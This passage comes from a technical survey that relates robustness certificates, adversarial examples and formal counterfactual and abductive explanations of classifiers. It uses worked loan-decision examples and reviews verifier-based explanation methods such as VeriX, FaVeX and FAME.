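Converting a certificate from l∞ to l1 leaves the certified radius unchanged, but that radius can be far smaller than the true l1 radius. The earlier linear classifier, with 784 weights of 1 or −1 and a score of −10, has an l∞ radius of about 0.013. The converted l1 certificate is therefore also about 0.013, although the true l1 radius is 10. An l∞ certificate from security research can thus be nearly useless for judging how short an explanation could be. Counterfactuals don't have this problem, because we can measure the distance to a known flip in any norm. That flip may not be the nearest in the new norm, but its distance is still an upper bound on the distance to the nearest one.

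### From one input to a test set

Certified accuracy at a distance ε is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly and for which a proof rules out any change of label within ε. Accuracy under attack is the share that it labels correctly and whose label a particular attack fails to change within ε. The true robust accuracy on the test set lies between the two.

The table gives recent figures for CIFAR-10, in percent. The first row shows the most robust l∞ model on the RobustBench leaderboard, as reported in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). The SortNet row and the four rows after it come from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), and the last row comes from Hu and colleagues. Adversarial training means training on attacked images, and certified training also reduces a provable upper bound on the error.

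| Network | Allowed change | Unaltered images | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, adversarial training | l∞, 8/255 | 93.6 | 75.3 | – |
| SortNet, Lipschitz constant of 1 | l∞, 8/255 | 54.8 | – | 40.4 |
| Adversarial training | l∞, 8/255 | 73.6 | 42.0 | about 0 |
| Certified training | l∞, 8/255 | 53.7 | 36.7 | 35.8 |
| Adversarial training | l∞, 2/255 | 88.7 | 72.4 | about 0 |
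| Certified training | l∞, 2/255 | 79.2 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| LipNeXt, Lipschitz constant of 1 | l2, 108/255 | 92.7 | – | 55.8 |

Melis and colleagues used the same seven-layer architecture for both kinds of training. At 8/255, the certified network's accuracy under attack and its proven accuracy differ by less than one percentage point, so we know its robust accuracy almost exactly. For the adversarially trained network, we know only that robust accuracy is at most 42%. The "about 0" means that α,β-CROWN certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images are very few, and failing to certify an image does not show that a change within the limit would flip its classification. The adversarially trained network may well be the more robust of the two, but nobody has proved it. Certified training makes robustness easier to prove, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered images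 by 20 percentage points.

The LipNeXt figure looks better partly because its task is easier. Certification at an l2 distance of 108/255 guarantees robustness to l∞ changes of just under 2/255, or about 0.0076, compared with 0.031 for a benchmark of 8/255. On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt model has 41.0% accuracy on unaltered images and 22.4% certified accuracy at an l2 distance of 1.

Small differences between certified training methods deserve caution. At 8/255, plain interval-based training reaches 35.3% and the method of Melis and colleagues reaches 35.8%. Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers often compare methods at a single setting of the trade-off between ordinary and certified accuracy, which can make one method look better than it is. When they tuned several methods across the whole trade-off, they found much less recent progress than earlier papers had suggested, especially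 at larger distances.

An average also hides differences between classes. *GF-Score* (2026) compares 17 CIFAR-10 models and finds that cats are consistently the most vulnerable class, while cars are most often the most robust. It uses the GREAT Score, which estimates robustness over the distribution of images from a generative model instead of adding up certificates for individual test images.

Certified accuracy counts only correctly classified inputs, so it leaves out some certificates that are useful for counterfactual explanations. For example, a certificate for a wrongly refused applicant is still a valid lower bound on how much that person would have to change. Conversely, the certified region around a correctly classified input x may include inputs whose true label differs from that of x, and the classifier gets those inputs wrong.

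### Can a sample show that a model is robust?

Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, object that testing selected inputs cannot settle whether a model is robust, and they call certification efforts "necessarily futile". In the version published in 2025, they soften this to "can be ineffective".

Cohen and colleagues define a classifier as certifiably robust if, for any input, one can easily obtain a guarantee that its prediction is constant within some set around that input. Izza and Marques-Silva formalise this as a requirement that any two inputs within a fixed distance ε of each other have the same label. A classifier with continuous features can satisfy this requirement only if it gives every input the same label. If two inputs have different labels, the straight line between them can be divided into steps shorter than ε. The label must change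 across at least one of these steps, and the endpoints of that step violate the requirement.

Izza and Marques-Silva give the example of a classifier with one feature, trained on five points. It assigns label 1 if the feature is at least 0.6946 and label 0 otherwise. The training point closest to this boundary is 0.7, so someone who tests only the training points will find the classifier robust for every ε below 0.0054. But it is not robust at 0.6946 for any ε. They conclude that a sample either misses such points, so the tester wrongly declares the model robust, or includes one and shows that it is not.

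They also confirmed the result on real networks. They gave a verifier two copies of the same network and had it search for two inputs within ε of each other that received different labels. For three networks, the verifier found such pairs in under a minute, even at ε = 0.001. For two convolutional networks, it timed out after an hour.

The mathematics is correct, but it does not undermine certificates for individual inputs. If the first bank's refusal provably stands for every change below 2.5, this remains true no matter how many other applicants are close to the boundary. The competition's verifiers likewise check one stated range of inputs at a time. When Izza and Marques-Silva write that any result showing a network in the competition to be robust is "necessarily incorrect", they treat a proof about one range as a claim about all inputs.

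Their formal version is stricter than the definition they quote. The quoted definition requires only "some set" around each input, which can be smaller for some inputs than for others, while the formula requires the same ε everywhere. In their example, the radius is 0.305 at 1.0 and 0.0054 at 0.7, and it is positive for every input except the boundary point, so the quoted definition still fails, but only there.

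One can also avoid sampling by computing a certificate for each input as it arrives. If the network has a known Lipschitz constant, this takes almost no extra computation, and the network can abstain when the certificate is too small. Izza and Marques-Silva acknowledge the option of abstaining, but note that it means training a different model instead of checking an existing one. A certificate for a single decision is enough for an applicant who wants to know about that decision.

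Certified accuracy is harder to defend than an individual certificate because it depends on a sample. It estimates how often a model's prediction is both correct and certified on inputs from the same source as the test set. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, an estimate of 35.8% has a margin of error of about one percentage point. Izza and Marques-Silva object that the assumed distribution may be wrong and that unlikely inputs can still occur. This is a good reason not to apply the figure to new kinds of images or summarise it by calling the model robust, but it doesn't cast doubt on the individual certificates used to calculate the figure.

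### Counting the labels that a search can reach

Robustness certificates concern the smallest change that flips an input to any other label, usually measured in a norm that few people would choose for an explanation. Kuriabov, Miller and Li (2026), in *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers*, instead use counterfactual search to test which labels an input can reach through changes a person could interpret, and summarise the results in a tolerance-region confusion matrix.

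An ordinary confusion matrix shows how often a classifier gives each label to inputs of each true class. The new matrix uses a tolerance region around each input, containing all inputs whose modification cost is at most τ. The entry in row i and column j is the share of class i inputs whose region contains an input that the classifier labels j. In a toy example with four classes and τ = 0.30, the ordinary matrix shows no errors, but 74% of class 0 inputs have a region that includes an input labeled 1, and none have a region that includes an input labeled 3.

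For images, the cost function combines the squared l2 distance with a penalty for changing pixels that are far apart. The penalty gives a pair of neighbouring pixels a weight of 0.12 and a pair ten pixels apart a weight of almost 1. This favours compact changes, such as altering one stroke of a digit, over faint noise across the whole image.

Kuriabov and colleagues tested four classifiers on 100 handwritten digits, ten of each. For every image, they searched for changes that would make the classifier predict each of the nine other digits, giving 900 combinations. Their vulnerability score is the number of successful searches divided by 1,000, so its maximum is 0.9. The table converts the scores back into counts.

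| Classifier | τ = 120 | τ = 350 | τ = 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 6 | 16 | 27 |
| Decision tree | 45 | 73 | 98 |
| Logistic regression | 106 | 206 | 278 |
| Convolutional network | 280 | 737 | 900 |

The convolutional network had the highest accuracy on the original images, but at the largest tolerance the searches turned every digit into every other digit. Kuriabov and colleagues conclude that the convolutional network is clearly the least robust model and the random forest the most robust.

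This comparison is less fair than it looks because a gradient search could work directly only on the convolutional network. Kuriabov and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate the other three classifiers, searched on the imitations, and then checked whether each result also changed the original classifier's label. A search may therefore fail because the imitation is poor near the boundary, even if a nearby input would change the random forest's label. An exact method for tree ensembles could find more than the 27 reachable combinations they found.

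The successes are not all firm evidence either, since some may not correspond to any known flip inside the region. Kuriabov and colleagues repeated each search with several weights on the modification cost. If the search succeeded at every weight, they counted the label as reachable at all three tolerances, whatever the modification cost of the changes it found.

Their measure of robust accuracy also differs from certified accuracy. It is the share of inputs whose region contains at least one point that the classifier labels correctly. Since every region includes the original input, a correctly classified input always counts, even if a tiny change would alter its label. The measure can therefore only rise as the tolerance grows, whereas certified accuracy can only fall as the certified distance grows.

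Unlike a single radius, the matrix shows which labels are within reach and in which direction confusion is likely. Adding certificates to it would require proving, for each unreached label, that no input in the region receives that label. Each entry in the matrix would then be marked as reachable, provably unreachable or unknown.

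## Which features must change

The robustness radius gives the distance to the nearest flip, but not which features change. A rejected loan applicant may care more about whether their income or their time in the job caused the refusal. A second form of the correspondence between explanations and attacks uses sets of features instead of distances.

### Contrastive and abductive explanations

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose change can flip the label. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features that guarantees the label as long as their values stay fixed, however the other features change. A set is minimal if every feature in it is needed, even if another such set has fewer features.

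Suppose a third bank approves anyone who has a steady job and either savings or a guarantor. Let x1, x2 and x3 be the job, savings and guarantor, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The rule is then "approve if x1 and (x2 or x3)", so the bank approves an applicant who has all three, (1, 1, 1).

Losing the job is enough for a refusal, so {1} is a contrastive explanation. Losing only the savings or only the guarantor does not change the decision, but losing both leads to a refusal, so {2, 3} is the other contrastive explanation. A job and savings ensure approval with or without a guarantor, so {1, 2} is an abductive explanation, and {1, 3} is one for the same reason. The job alone does not ensure approval, because the applicant could lose both the savings and the guarantor.

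Here the smallest contrastive explanation has one feature, so changing one feature can flip the prediction. In general, the size of the smallest contrastive explanation equals the robustness radius under l0, the distance that counts changed features.

### Adding a distance limit

These definitions allow a feature to change by any amount, whereas attacks and certificates concern changes up to some distance ε. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) therefore adds this limit to both definitions. A restricted contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features for which changing only those features can change the prediction while the input stays within ε of the original. A restricted abductive explanation is a minimal set of features that, when held fixed, ensures that no change to the other features within ε changes the prediction.

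If at most one of the third bank's features may change, {1} is the only contrastive explanation left, because {2, 3} needs two changes. It is also the only abductive explanation, since an applicant who keeps the job and loses at most one of the other two features still gets the loan.

A restricted contrastive explanation exists exactly when there is a flip within ε. Given such a flip, we can remove features from the set it changes until every remaining feature is needed for a flip, and the remaining set is a contrastive explanation. Conversely, by definition, every restricted contrastive explanation requires a flip within ε. Izza and Marques-Silva (2024) note in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* that if there is no flip, there are no contrastive explanations and the only abductive explanation is the empty set. A certificate that there is no flip within ε therefore proves that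 no feature has to be held fixed to preserve the prediction within that distance.

The applicant refused by the second bank shows how the sets change with ε. The score is 3 × income + 4 × years − 20, with income in tens of thousands of pounds, and the applicant is 10 points short. Under l∞, each feature may change by up to ε.

| ε | Contrastive explanations | Abductive explanations |
|---|---|---|
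| below 1.43 | none | the empty set |
| 1.43 to 2.5 | {income, years} | {income} and {years} |
| 2.5 to 3.33 | {years} | {years} |
| 3.33 or more | {income} and {years} | {income, years} |

Contrastive explanations first appear at ε = 1.43, which is the l∞ radius. At ε = 2.5, changing years alone can flip the label, so {income, years} is no longer minimal. The number of abductive explanations drops from two to one here, although Huang and Marques-Silva state that it never falls as ε grows. They prove only that a set of features that can flip the label within one distance can also do so within any larger distance.

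### Why each kind determines the other

Each abductive explanation of the third bank's approval shares a feature with each contrastive explanation. For example, {1, 2} shares feature 1 with {1} and feature 2 with {2, 3}. A set that shares at least one feature with every set in a collection is a hitting set of that collection. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and the contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the abductive ones.

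Fixing a set of features S guarantees the label exactly when every flip changes a feature in S. The features that a flip changes always include a contrastive explanation, and for every contrastive explanation, some flip changes exactly those features. S therefore guarantees the label exactly when it contains at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. The minimal sets that do so are the abductive explanations.

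For the reverse, suppose we free a set of features Y and fix the rest. The label can flip exactly when the fixed features do not guarantee it, which means they do not contain a whole abductive explanation. So for a flip to be possible, Y must include at least one feature from every abductive explanation. Both arguments also hold for flips within ε, provided that ε and the norm are the same on both sides.

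The idea comes from Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosing faulty systems. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) applied it to adversarial examples in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, but their result concerns rules that hold for all inputs. They define an absolute explanation as a minimal list of feature values that guarantees a label for every input that has them, such as "job and savings" for approval. A counterexample is a minimal list that guarantees a different label, such as "no job" or "no savings and no guarantor". Every explanation must contradict every counterexample on at least one feature, because otherwise some input could match both and would have two labels.

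An input's nearest adversarial example comes from the counterexample that takes the least change to satisfy. For (1, 1, 1), that is "no job", which takes one change, while "no savings and no guarantor" takes two.

The explanations for a single input can differ considerably from the global lists, which are the same for every input. An applicant with a job and savings but no guarantor is the input (1, 1, 0). This applicant's contrastive explanations are {1} and {2}, because the guarantor is already missing, and the only abductive explanation is {1, 2}. Huang and Marques-Silva note that the 2019 result does not readily apply to explanations of a single input. They credit the duality for these explanations to a 2020 paper by the same three researchers and Nicholas Asher, and extend it to explanations with a distance limit.

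In small experiments in 2019, Ignatiev and colleagues trained networks to tell a handwritten 5 from a 6, made every pixel black or white, and let only a small patch of the image vary. For one 5, the patch had 20 pixels, and making any one of them black guaranteed the answer 5, whatever the other 19 were. This gave 20 explanations of one pixel each. A counterexample has to contradict all 20, so the only one was an entirely white patch, which made the network answer 6.

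### Finding an explanation with a verifier

Huang and Marques-Silva find an abductive explanation by calling a robustness verifier once per feature. They start with every feature fixed, then free one and check whether there is now a flip within ε. If there is, they fix the feature again, and otherwise they leave it free. They test each remaining feature in the same way, keeping free the features they have already left free. The features still fixed at the end form the explanation.

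For the third bank, with no limit on the number of changes, the steps are:

| Feature tested | Features free | Flip | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (0, 1, 1) | fix 1 |
| 2 | 2 | none | leave 2 free |
| 3 | 2 and 3 | (1, 0, 0) | fix 3 |

The result is {1, 3}. Testing feature 3 before feature 2 gives {1, 2} instead. If at most one feature may change, the last test finds no flip, and the result is {1}.

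The result is minimal because, for each feature left fixed, the verifier found a flip when that feature was freed. Later steps only free more features, so freeing it at the end would still allow that flip. Each test has to keep the previously freed features free, because features can be harmless to free separately but not together, as savings and the guarantor are.

Finding a contrastive explanation takes the same number of questions. The search starts with every feature free and fixes one at a time, keeping it fixed if the prediction can still flip.

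Any verifier works if it can hold chosen features fixed, reports only real flips, and finds a flip whenever one exists. If the verifier times out on a query, Huang and Marques-Silva assume a flip exists and fix the feature. The final set of fixed features still guarantees the label, but some of them may be unnecessary.

Earlier methods, which had no distance limit, could explain networks with about 20 ReLUs. Huang and Marques-Silva tested their distance-limited method on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. The method makes one query per input, so each explanation took five queries for these five-input networks and would take 784 for an image with 784 pixels.

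The method finds a minimal set, but not necessarily the smallest one. *Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) gives a way to bound how far the set is from the smallest size. Every abductive explanation must contain each feature that can flip the label by itself, and at least one feature from each pair that can flip it together. Its size is therefore at least the number of such single features plus the fewest features needed to include one from each remaining pair. For the third bank this lower bound is 1 + 1 = 2, so {1, 3} is as small as possible. If the lower bound is 5 and the method has found a set of 7, that set is at most 1.4 times the smallest size.

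### VeriX and its successors

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applies the one-question-per-feature method to images. Whenever the verifier finds an input that changes the classification, VeriX keeps it, so every pixel in the explanation comes with a counterfactual without extra computation. VeriX measures how much the network's confidence drops when each pixel changes, and tests the least sensitive pixels first.

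For handwritten digits, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 5% of the brightness range, the average explanation contained 181 of the 784 pixels and took about three minutes to compute. When the pixels were tested in random order, the average rose to 294. An incomplete verifier took under two minutes but kept 331 pixels in the explanation, because for many of them it could not prove that a change would leave the classification the same. For traffic signs, with changes of up to 0.5%, explanations averaged 357 pixels and took 14 minutes.

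Wu and colleagues compared VeriX with Anchors, a popular method without formal guarantees. They kept the pixels that Anchors selected and replaced the rest with parts of other images, 1,000 times per image. The label stayed the same every time for only 37 of 100 digit explanations. This shows that Anchors' explanations are unreliable, but the comparison is uneven because VeriX's guarantees don't cover changes this large.

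VeriX+, the successor to VeriX, tests groups of pixels together and splits a group in half when the verifier cannot prove that changing it leaves the prediction the same. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) introduces FaVeX, which also starts with groups but switches to single pixels once the verifier fails on a group. It looks for each new flip near the point where the previous search ended, changing only the newly freed pixels. On small networks, FaVeX was up to 16 times as fast as a search by groups alone, and most of the gain came from the quicker search for flips.

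With the usual definition and a limit of 60 seconds per question, the verifier found no flips on the two larger networks, so every pixel in the explanation was there only because of a timeout. FaVeX therefore puts such pixels in a separate "unknown" group and lets them vary in later tests, which gives the search more inputs to try and makes flips easier to find.

The table shows results for handwritten digits. The ReLU counts for the two convolutional networks are for CIFAR-10 photographs, which are slightly larger.

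| ReLUs | ε | Images tested | Pixels in the explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 100 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| 100 | 0.2 | 100 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| about 25,000 | 0.25 | 10 | 255 (160 with a flip, 94 unknown) | 10 minutes |
| about 230,000 | 0.25 | 3 | 457 (207 with a flip, 249 unknown) | 74 minutes |

With the usual definition, the largest network took four hours per image. On CIFAR-10 photographs it took seven hours, and the new definition cut this to under two.

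The new definition can lead to a larger explanation, as the third bank's rule shows. Suppose the verifier times out when it tests savings. The usual method fixes savings, finds that the guarantor can safely vary, and returns {1, 2}. FaVeX leaves savings free, so its next test finds the refusal at (1, 0, 0), and it returns all three features, with savings marked as unknown. A pixel "with a flip" may therefore matter only in combination with unknown pixels. De Palma and colleagues' definition requires that the verifier could not have cleared any further feature, but here it could have cleared the guarantor. The same happens in their nine-feature illustration.

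*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing an order by freeing many features at once. It uses a linear bound on the network's scores to compute the most each feature could contribute towards a flip. If the contributions of a group add up to less than the current label's lead, the whole group is safe to free. For the second bank's refused applicant at ε = 2, income can add at most 6 points and years at most 8. Each is below the 10 points needed for a flip, but their total of 14 is above it, so only one can be freed. After freeing a group, FAME recomputes the bounds and tries to free more.

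| Network | VeriX+: pixels, seconds | FAME: pixels, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280, 13.9 | 225, 8.8 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160, 56.7 | 122, 5.6 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313, 56.2 | 333, 5.3 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338, 185.0 | 322, 7.4 |

FAME was faster than VeriX+ on all four networks and produced smaller explanations on three. Its explanations were larger on the fully connected traffic-sign network, although Boumazouza and colleagues write that FAME consistently produces smaller ones. FAME's sets can contain unnecessary pixels and still be smaller than VeriX+'s minimal sets, because minimal sets can differ greatly in size and the order in which a method frees the pixels determines which one it finds. Boumazouza and colleagues also report the first formal explanations for a residual network (one with shortcut connections between layers)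 on CIFAR-10. They used ε = 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs, so their explanation sizes and times are not comparable with those of FaVeX.

Izza and Marques-Silva built SwiftCXp to find contrastive explanations. Although they criticize claims that whole models are robust, they too rely on a verifier to settle questions about single inputs. To find the features that must change, SwiftCXp repeatedly splits the candidates into groups and tests the groups in parallel on 30 processors. On a small fully connected digit network with ε = 0.08, the average explanation had 66 pixels and took a minute and a half. On a convolutional one with ε = 0.15, it had 572 pixels and took 16 minutes. When each pixel can change only a little, changing the prediction may require altering hundreds of them.

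The structure of the network can also reduce the computation needed for explanations. A neural additive model runs a separate small network on each feature and adds up the results, so features cannot interact. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) presents a method for these models in which the number of verifier queries grows only logarithmically with the number of features. For most networks, the verifier remains the bottleneck. The largest network explained with FaVeX has 17 million parameters, which De Palma and colleagues call small compared with many networks in practical use.

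### Large explanations and small distances

An explanation that lists 457 pixels, more than half the image, is little use to a person. Removing the distance limit usually makes the list longer. For any linear score whose features can take any value, such as the second bank's, every feature with a nonzero weight must be in the explanation.

A distance limit can make the explanation shorter, but the explanation then covers only changes within that limit. At ε = 3, the only abductive explanation for the refused applicant is {years}. This means that, with one year in the job, no change in income of up to £30,000 would have been enough. This statement is useful, but it would be false without the limit, because £33,400 more would have been enough.

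A meaningful limit is harder to choose for images. Wu and colleagues show one handwritten 0 for which the explanation is empty at 1%, because no change that small can alter the label. As the limit rises towards 100%, more pixels have to stay fixed. Wu and colleagues suggest colouring each pixel by the largest limit at which it can still vary, so that the user sees the whole range of limits instead of one chosen arbitrarily.

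Another remedy, used by Bassan and Katz, is to group related features into "bundles" and fix or free each bundle as a whole. For example, dividing a digit image into blocks of 7 by 7 pixels gives 16 bundles, so finding an explanation takes 16 questions, and the explanation contains at most 16 bundles. The guarantee is as strong as before, but a block has to stay fixed even if only one of its pixels matters.

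Ruling out impossible inputs can also shorten an abductive explanation, because it removes inputs that would flip the decision. If the third bank's applicant cannot lose the guarantor, {2, 3} is no longer a contrastive explanation, and the job alone guarantees approval. Izza and Marques-Silva allow for such constraints in their definition of an adversarial example.

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) also describes probabilistic explanations, which are smaller but give a weaker guarantee. If the other two features are equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of each other, the job alone leads to approval in three cases out of four. Someone who accepts 75% certainty therefore needs one feature instead of two. Huang and Marques-Silva doubt that this will work for deep networks, because such probabilities are hard to compute.

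*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) replaces some of the exact values with inequalities, such as x1 ≥ 3 and x1 − x2 ≥ 1. Such an explanation can cover many inputs, but in tests on handwritten digits, the method's running time rose faster with the number of layers than VeriX's did.

Some explanations are large because the network depends on many features. For one handwritten 2, the pixels that VeriX fixed included much of the dark background as well as the stroke. White pixels on the left or in the middle could have made the digit a 0 or a 3, so the network's answer depended on those areas staying dark. An explanation that showed only the stroke would be easier to read, but it would not guarantee the label.

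## When a flip is an error and when it is an explanation

The distances, certificates and feature sets described so far depend only on the classifier's own labels, whether or not those labels are right. If someone alters a handwritten 2 and the network labels it a 3, the network may have made a mistake, or the digit may now look like a 3. Researchers disagree about whether adversarial examples differ from counterfactual explanations because the classifier gets them wrong, or because of distance, meaning or purpose.

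### Distance and realism

Wachter and colleagues hold that adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations both rely on the smallest change that flips a classification, given the right distance measure. But they object that the usual attacks make small changes to many variables, whereas an explanation should change only a few. They also suspect that altered images fool networks because these images lie slightly outside the space of real ones. They consider it at least as important for a counterfactual to describe a possible world as to be close to the original input.

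On this view, explanations and attacks solve the same minimisation problem but with different choices of the distance d and the permitted set P. The earlier examples support this. Using the l1 distance gave the second bank's refused applicant a single readable reason, and restricting race to 0 or 1 removed impossible values from the law school results.

Browne and Swift reply with an attack by Su and colleagues that makes a network mislabel most images by altering a single well-chosen pixel. No change could involve fewer features, and people can see it, but it is still useless as an explanation. As for impossible images, Browne and Swift grant that such specific noise is unlikely to arise by chance. But people see manipulated images all the time, and some adversarial images still fool networks after being printed and photographed with a cheap camera.

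The one-pixel attack shows that changing only a few features is not enough to make a flip an explanation. The printouts are weaker evidence because they show only that adversarial images are possible. Wachter and colleagues could instead require inputs that are likely to occur without an attacker, and the printouts would not meet that requirement.

Freiesleben doubts that a better distance measure would remove the problem. The altered images that Szegedy and colleagues found look almost identical to the originals. A measure that matched human judgement would therefore place them close to the originals, and a search would still find them.

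### Meaning

Browne and Swift think the difference lies in what the inputs mean to people. Mathematically, a list of pixel values is no different from a list containing income and grades. But people learn something from hearing that a higher income would have secured the loan, and nothing from hearing that a photograph counted as a building because of the redness of one pixel. The explanation doesn't have to justify the decision. For example, if changing an applicant's race would flip a hiring decision, that explains the decision even if it only gives a reason to disregard the result.

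This would explain why the same computation seems helpful for loans and baffling for photographs. For images, Browne and Swift suggest describing changes in the network's internal units instead of its pixels, if researchers can work out what the units stand for. For example, an explanation might be that the network would have classified the image as a car instead of a building if a unit that generally responds to hubcaps had been more active. When Browne and Swift wrote in 2020, researchers had found a unit that responded to many kinds of sports ball, but also one that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

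Freiesleben gives counterexamples from both fields. Ballet and colleagues ask experts which features of tabular data are irrelevant to a decision, then attack the classifier by changing those features, each of which has a clear meaning. One published counterfactual for a handwritten digit shows that a network relies on the line at the lower left to tell a 6 from a 5, although no single pixel represents a line. Whether a person can understand a flip depends partly on whether the changed features have meaning, but a flip can be easy to understand and still be an error.

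### Purpose

In their review *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) argue that "counterfactual explanation" and "adversarial example" are not interchangeable terms. In a passage that Freiesleben quotes, they write that the optimisation problems are similar but "the desiderata are different". Attackers want changes that nobody notices, while people who need an explanation want few changes, a realistic result and something they can act on. A flip caused by a change too small to notice can therefore succeed as an attack but fail as an explanation.

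Freiesleben objects that these aims vary with the user. An attacker may prefer a realistic input because it is less conspicuous, and someone may ask for an explanation to learn how to deceive the system. On this argument, a definition should not depend on anyone's intentions. The purpose of a search method is also a poor guide to its output, since attacks and explanation methods that search in the same way return similar points.

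### The true label

Freiesleben's own proposal rests on the true label and on closeness. For a classifier f, a distance d and a limit ε, the definitions are:

- An alternative to x is any input x' with f(x') ≠ f(x), in other words a flip.
- An ε-alternative is a flip with d(x, x') < ε.
- A counterfactual is a flip at the smallest possible distance from x.
- An adversarial is an ε-alternative that the classifier gives a label other than its true one.

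A counterfactual explanation presents a counterfactual in a form people can understand, and an adversarial example depicts an adversarial. Some inputs have no true label because they are unrealistic or experts disagree about them, so they cannot be adversarials.

These categories overlap in the example of the first bank, which subtracts five points for every open loan and lends at a score of 40. Suppose people repay only if they score at least 42, and take repayment as the true label. The refused applicant, who has an income of £30,000 and one loan, scores 25, so the refusal is correct. If only income can change and ε is 20, the definitions apply as follows.

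| Income | Score | Bank's decision | Would repay | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £44,000 | 39 | refuse | no | not a flip |
| £45,000 | 40 | lend | no | counterfactual and adversarial |
| £46,000 | 41 | lend | no | adversarial only |
| £48,000 | 43 | lend | yes | flip, but neither |

If people repaid from a score of 38 upwards, the flip at £45,000 would be a counterfactual but not an adversarial.

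Freiesleben requires a counterfactual to be the nearest flip because a larger change can include features that don't matter. Suppose two flips are identical except that one also changes the applicant's gender, which has no effect on the decision. Someone who hears only that one will think that gender mattered. An attack that changes the input more than necessary still works, and may be more reliable. Freiesleben regards closeness as less essential to explanations than misclassification is to attacks. A flip that is nearly the nearest may still be a useful explanation, but an input that is classified correctly is not an attack.

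Other definitions distinguish adversarial examples from other counterfactuals differently. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) requires an adversarial change to leave the true label unchanged. This agrees with Freiesleben's definition when there are two labels and the original is correctly classified, but it may not when there are more labels. If someone alters a 3 until people see an 8 and the network classifies it as a 5, the result is adversarial under Freiesleben's definition but not under the other. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) instead treats a counterfactual as an adversarial example if the change is small enough. This does not need true labels, but a small change can sometimes turn one digit into another.

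### A classifier that is always right

Freiesleben's main argument against treating counterfactuals and adversarial examples as the same objects uses a perfect image classifier, one that correctly labels every input that has a true label. A search for the nearest flip still works on this classifier. Starting from a 3, it might return a similar-looking 9. That image really is a 9, so the classifier has made no error. The classifier therefore has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples.

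This argument succeeds if an adversarial example has to be a mistake. It doesn't refute the claim that both fields solve the same problem, because the formula Browne and Swift use doesn't include the true label. DeepFool would still run on the perfect classifier and return its nearest flip. The disagreement is partly about whether "adversarial example" should mean the output of such a search or a kind of error. Freiesleben's usage is closer to what people worry about, since an attacker gains nothing when the classifier is right.

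The argument also leaves out the many images between the 3 and the 9 that are not clearly any digit. The perfect classifier must label these too, and its nearest flip may well be one of them. Such an image would be a counterfactual whose label is neither right nor wrong, and it would make a poor explanation.

In real image classifiers, a search that ignores true labels often finds errors. Freiesleben's explanation is that training images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, and images of different classes tend to be far apart. The nearest flip is therefore likely to lie in a region with no training examples, where the network's labels are unreliable. Tabular data usually have fewer features with simpler relationships, so more flips are correct.

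### What a certificate rules out

Certificates are meant to rule out adversarial examples, but their formal definition does not mention the true label (see, for example, *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, 2022). *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) distinguishes "constant in the ball" robustness from "exact in the ball" robustness, which requires the classifier to agree with the true label throughout the ball.

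A certificate rules out errors in the region if the classifier labels x correctly and every input in the region has the same true label as x. If either condition fails, the region may contain errors. Suppose again that the first bank lends from a score of 40, people repay from 42, and only income can change. An applicant who scores 41 gets the loan but will not repay it. The bank's decision provably stays the same for any change in income of up to £900, and it is wrong throughout that range. An applicant who scores 50 gets the loan and will repay it. The bank would still lend if this applicant earned up to £10,000 less, but the applicant would default after a drop of more than £8,000.

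Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write ε*(x) for the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true label. For a correctly classified input, comparing this with the robustness radius r(x) shows which kind of error to expect:

- If r(x) is smaller than ε*(x), the nearest flip is an error, unless it has no true label. For the refused applicant with a score of 25, r(x) is 15 and ε*(x) is 17.
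- If r(x) is larger than ε*(x), the classifier misses a real change of class. For the applicant with a score of 50, r(x) is 10 and ε*(x) is 8.

The bank's single misplaced threshold causes both errors. Increasing the radius helps only until it reaches ε*(x), so a larger radius does not always mean a better classifier. Freiesleben likewise rejects Sharma and colleagues' proposal to score the robustness of models for tabular data by counterfactual distances.

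### Real changes that a classifier misses

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) introduced the term "invariance-based adversarial examples" in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* for inputs whose true label has changed although the classifier's answer has not. They built an image classifier that can run backwards. Its output contains as many numbers as the image, but only some of them determine the label. They combined the label-determining numbers from one image with the remaining numbers from another, and ran the network backwards. The resulting images looked like the second image, but the network gave them exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet labels as the first. The changes can be any size, so these examples do not show that a certified region contains errors.

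*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) examines changes within a distance limit. In its extreme case, a classifier gives every input the same label. Its robustness radius is infinite at every input, but it misses every change in the true class. In a more realistic example, the classifier first makes each pixel black or white, depending on whether its brightness is above 0.5. This resists most l∞ changes, but it can turn an image of a 1 and an image of a 4 into the same black-and-white image.

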